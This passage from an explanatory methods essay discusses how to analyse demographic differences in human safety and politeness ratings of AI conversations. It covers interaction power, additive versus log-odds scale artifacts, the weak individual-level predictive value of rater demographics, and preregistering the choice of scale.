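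The number of conversations also limits which interactions a study can detect. If the gap between groups varies across conversations with a standard deviation of 15 points, a study with ten mild and ten severe conversations could reliably detect only interactions of about 19 points or more, however many people took part.

Recruiting at random leaves small groups with few ratings. When Mehrotra and colleagues sampled human politeness ratings uniformly, an average of nine came from people aged 50 and over. Targeting the groups whose ratings a language model predicted worst raised this to 12 and reduced the error for the oldest group from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points, but the average error across the three age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points. Equal quotas for each group would be better for studying interactions.

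VanderWeele and Knol note that when both factors raise the outcome and interact positively, tests for interaction generally have more power on the additive scale than on the multiplicative scale. If a result is significant in percentage points but not in ratios, there may simply be too little data to detect it in ratios.

### Why a scale artifact replicates

Replication guards against chance findings but not against scale artifacts, which are systematic. Suppose the logit model without an interaction is exactly right for groups A and B. If researchers repeated the study with new raters and 1,000 labels for each rate, about 99% of the repetitions would still find a significantly larger rise in percentage points for group B. Likewise, Maurer and colleagues found effects in both halves of a dataset, but this does not rule out a scale artifact.

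A replication is more informative if it changes the baseline. Under the same logit model, making the content harsh enough would raise A's rate from 61% to 85% and B's from 85% to 95%. Group A would then have the larger rise, 24 points compared with 10. If group B really had a larger latent reaction, its latent reaction to the harsher content would also be larger than group A's.

Testing predictions on new data has the same limitation. If the logit model is right, a linear regression with a product term will predict new labels better than one without it, because the product term helps the regression approximate the logit curve. Better prediction therefore would not show that the groups react differently on the latent scale.

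### Real differences that predict little

A group difference can also be real but nearly useless for predicting what one person will say. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual ratings in five datasets, with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. The model was given the text alone or the text with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

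For people whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat. The identification number improved them much more, and using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. Demographics added almost nothing to the predictions for people the model had not seen. Orlikowski and colleagues also found that demographics helped mainly with raters whose combination of traits was unique, which suggests that the model used the traits to identify individuals.

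All the raters were in the US, and most of the experiments used a single model, Llama 3 8B. The safety ratings came from only 104 people, so the model had little chance to learn small group effects. Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in another setting, where demographics, but not identification numbers, improved predictions.

Group differences may still be real even if the result is general. Suppose raters and conversations vary as much as in Homan and colleagues' model, two equally large groups differ by 0.3 on its latent scale, and half of all labels are "unsafe". One group would then say "unsafe" 46% of the time and the other 54%. For a developer with many users, 8 percentage points is a large gap. But a guess at a single label would be right only 54% of the time if based on the rater's group, compared with 69% if based on how strict that rater was.

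If one group uses the ends of a rating scale more often, knowing a person's group helps predict their ratings, even if both groups perceive the same harm.

### Choosing the scale before seeing the data

One objection to this procedure is that an analyst who calculates results on many scales can publish only the most favorable one. This is a real risk because, if group and severity both matter and the sample is large enough, anyone who tries both differences and ratios will find an interaction on at least one scale.

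Reporting a single scale does not prevent this, because readers cannot tell why the authors chose it. In *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, the 45 trial reports that used only a relative scale contained significant differences between patient groups more often than the other seven, and also contained spin more often. This is weak evidence because the comparison group is so small, and it cannot show that anyone picked the scale for its result.

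The better reply is to preregister the analysis, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. The plan should name the groups, the main quantity and its scale, the expected direction, the alternative links, and the conclusion to draw if the scales disagree. VanderWeele and Knol discuss a similar remedy for searches through many subgroups, which is to use existing knowledge to choose the most likely ones in advance. If the subgroups aren't chosen in advance, the analyst can divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests.

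Testing several scales is less of a problem if the claim has to hold on all of them. If an analyst claims that group B reacts more strongly on each of four named scales, and requires a significant result on every one, no correction for multiple tests is needed. Adding a scale only makes the claim harder to support.

Preregistering a scale does not make it the right one. If an analyst had preregistered percentage points for groups A and B, no one could suspect them of picking that scale after seeing the 10-point interaction. But another analyst who had preregistered log-odds would still have found no clear difference.
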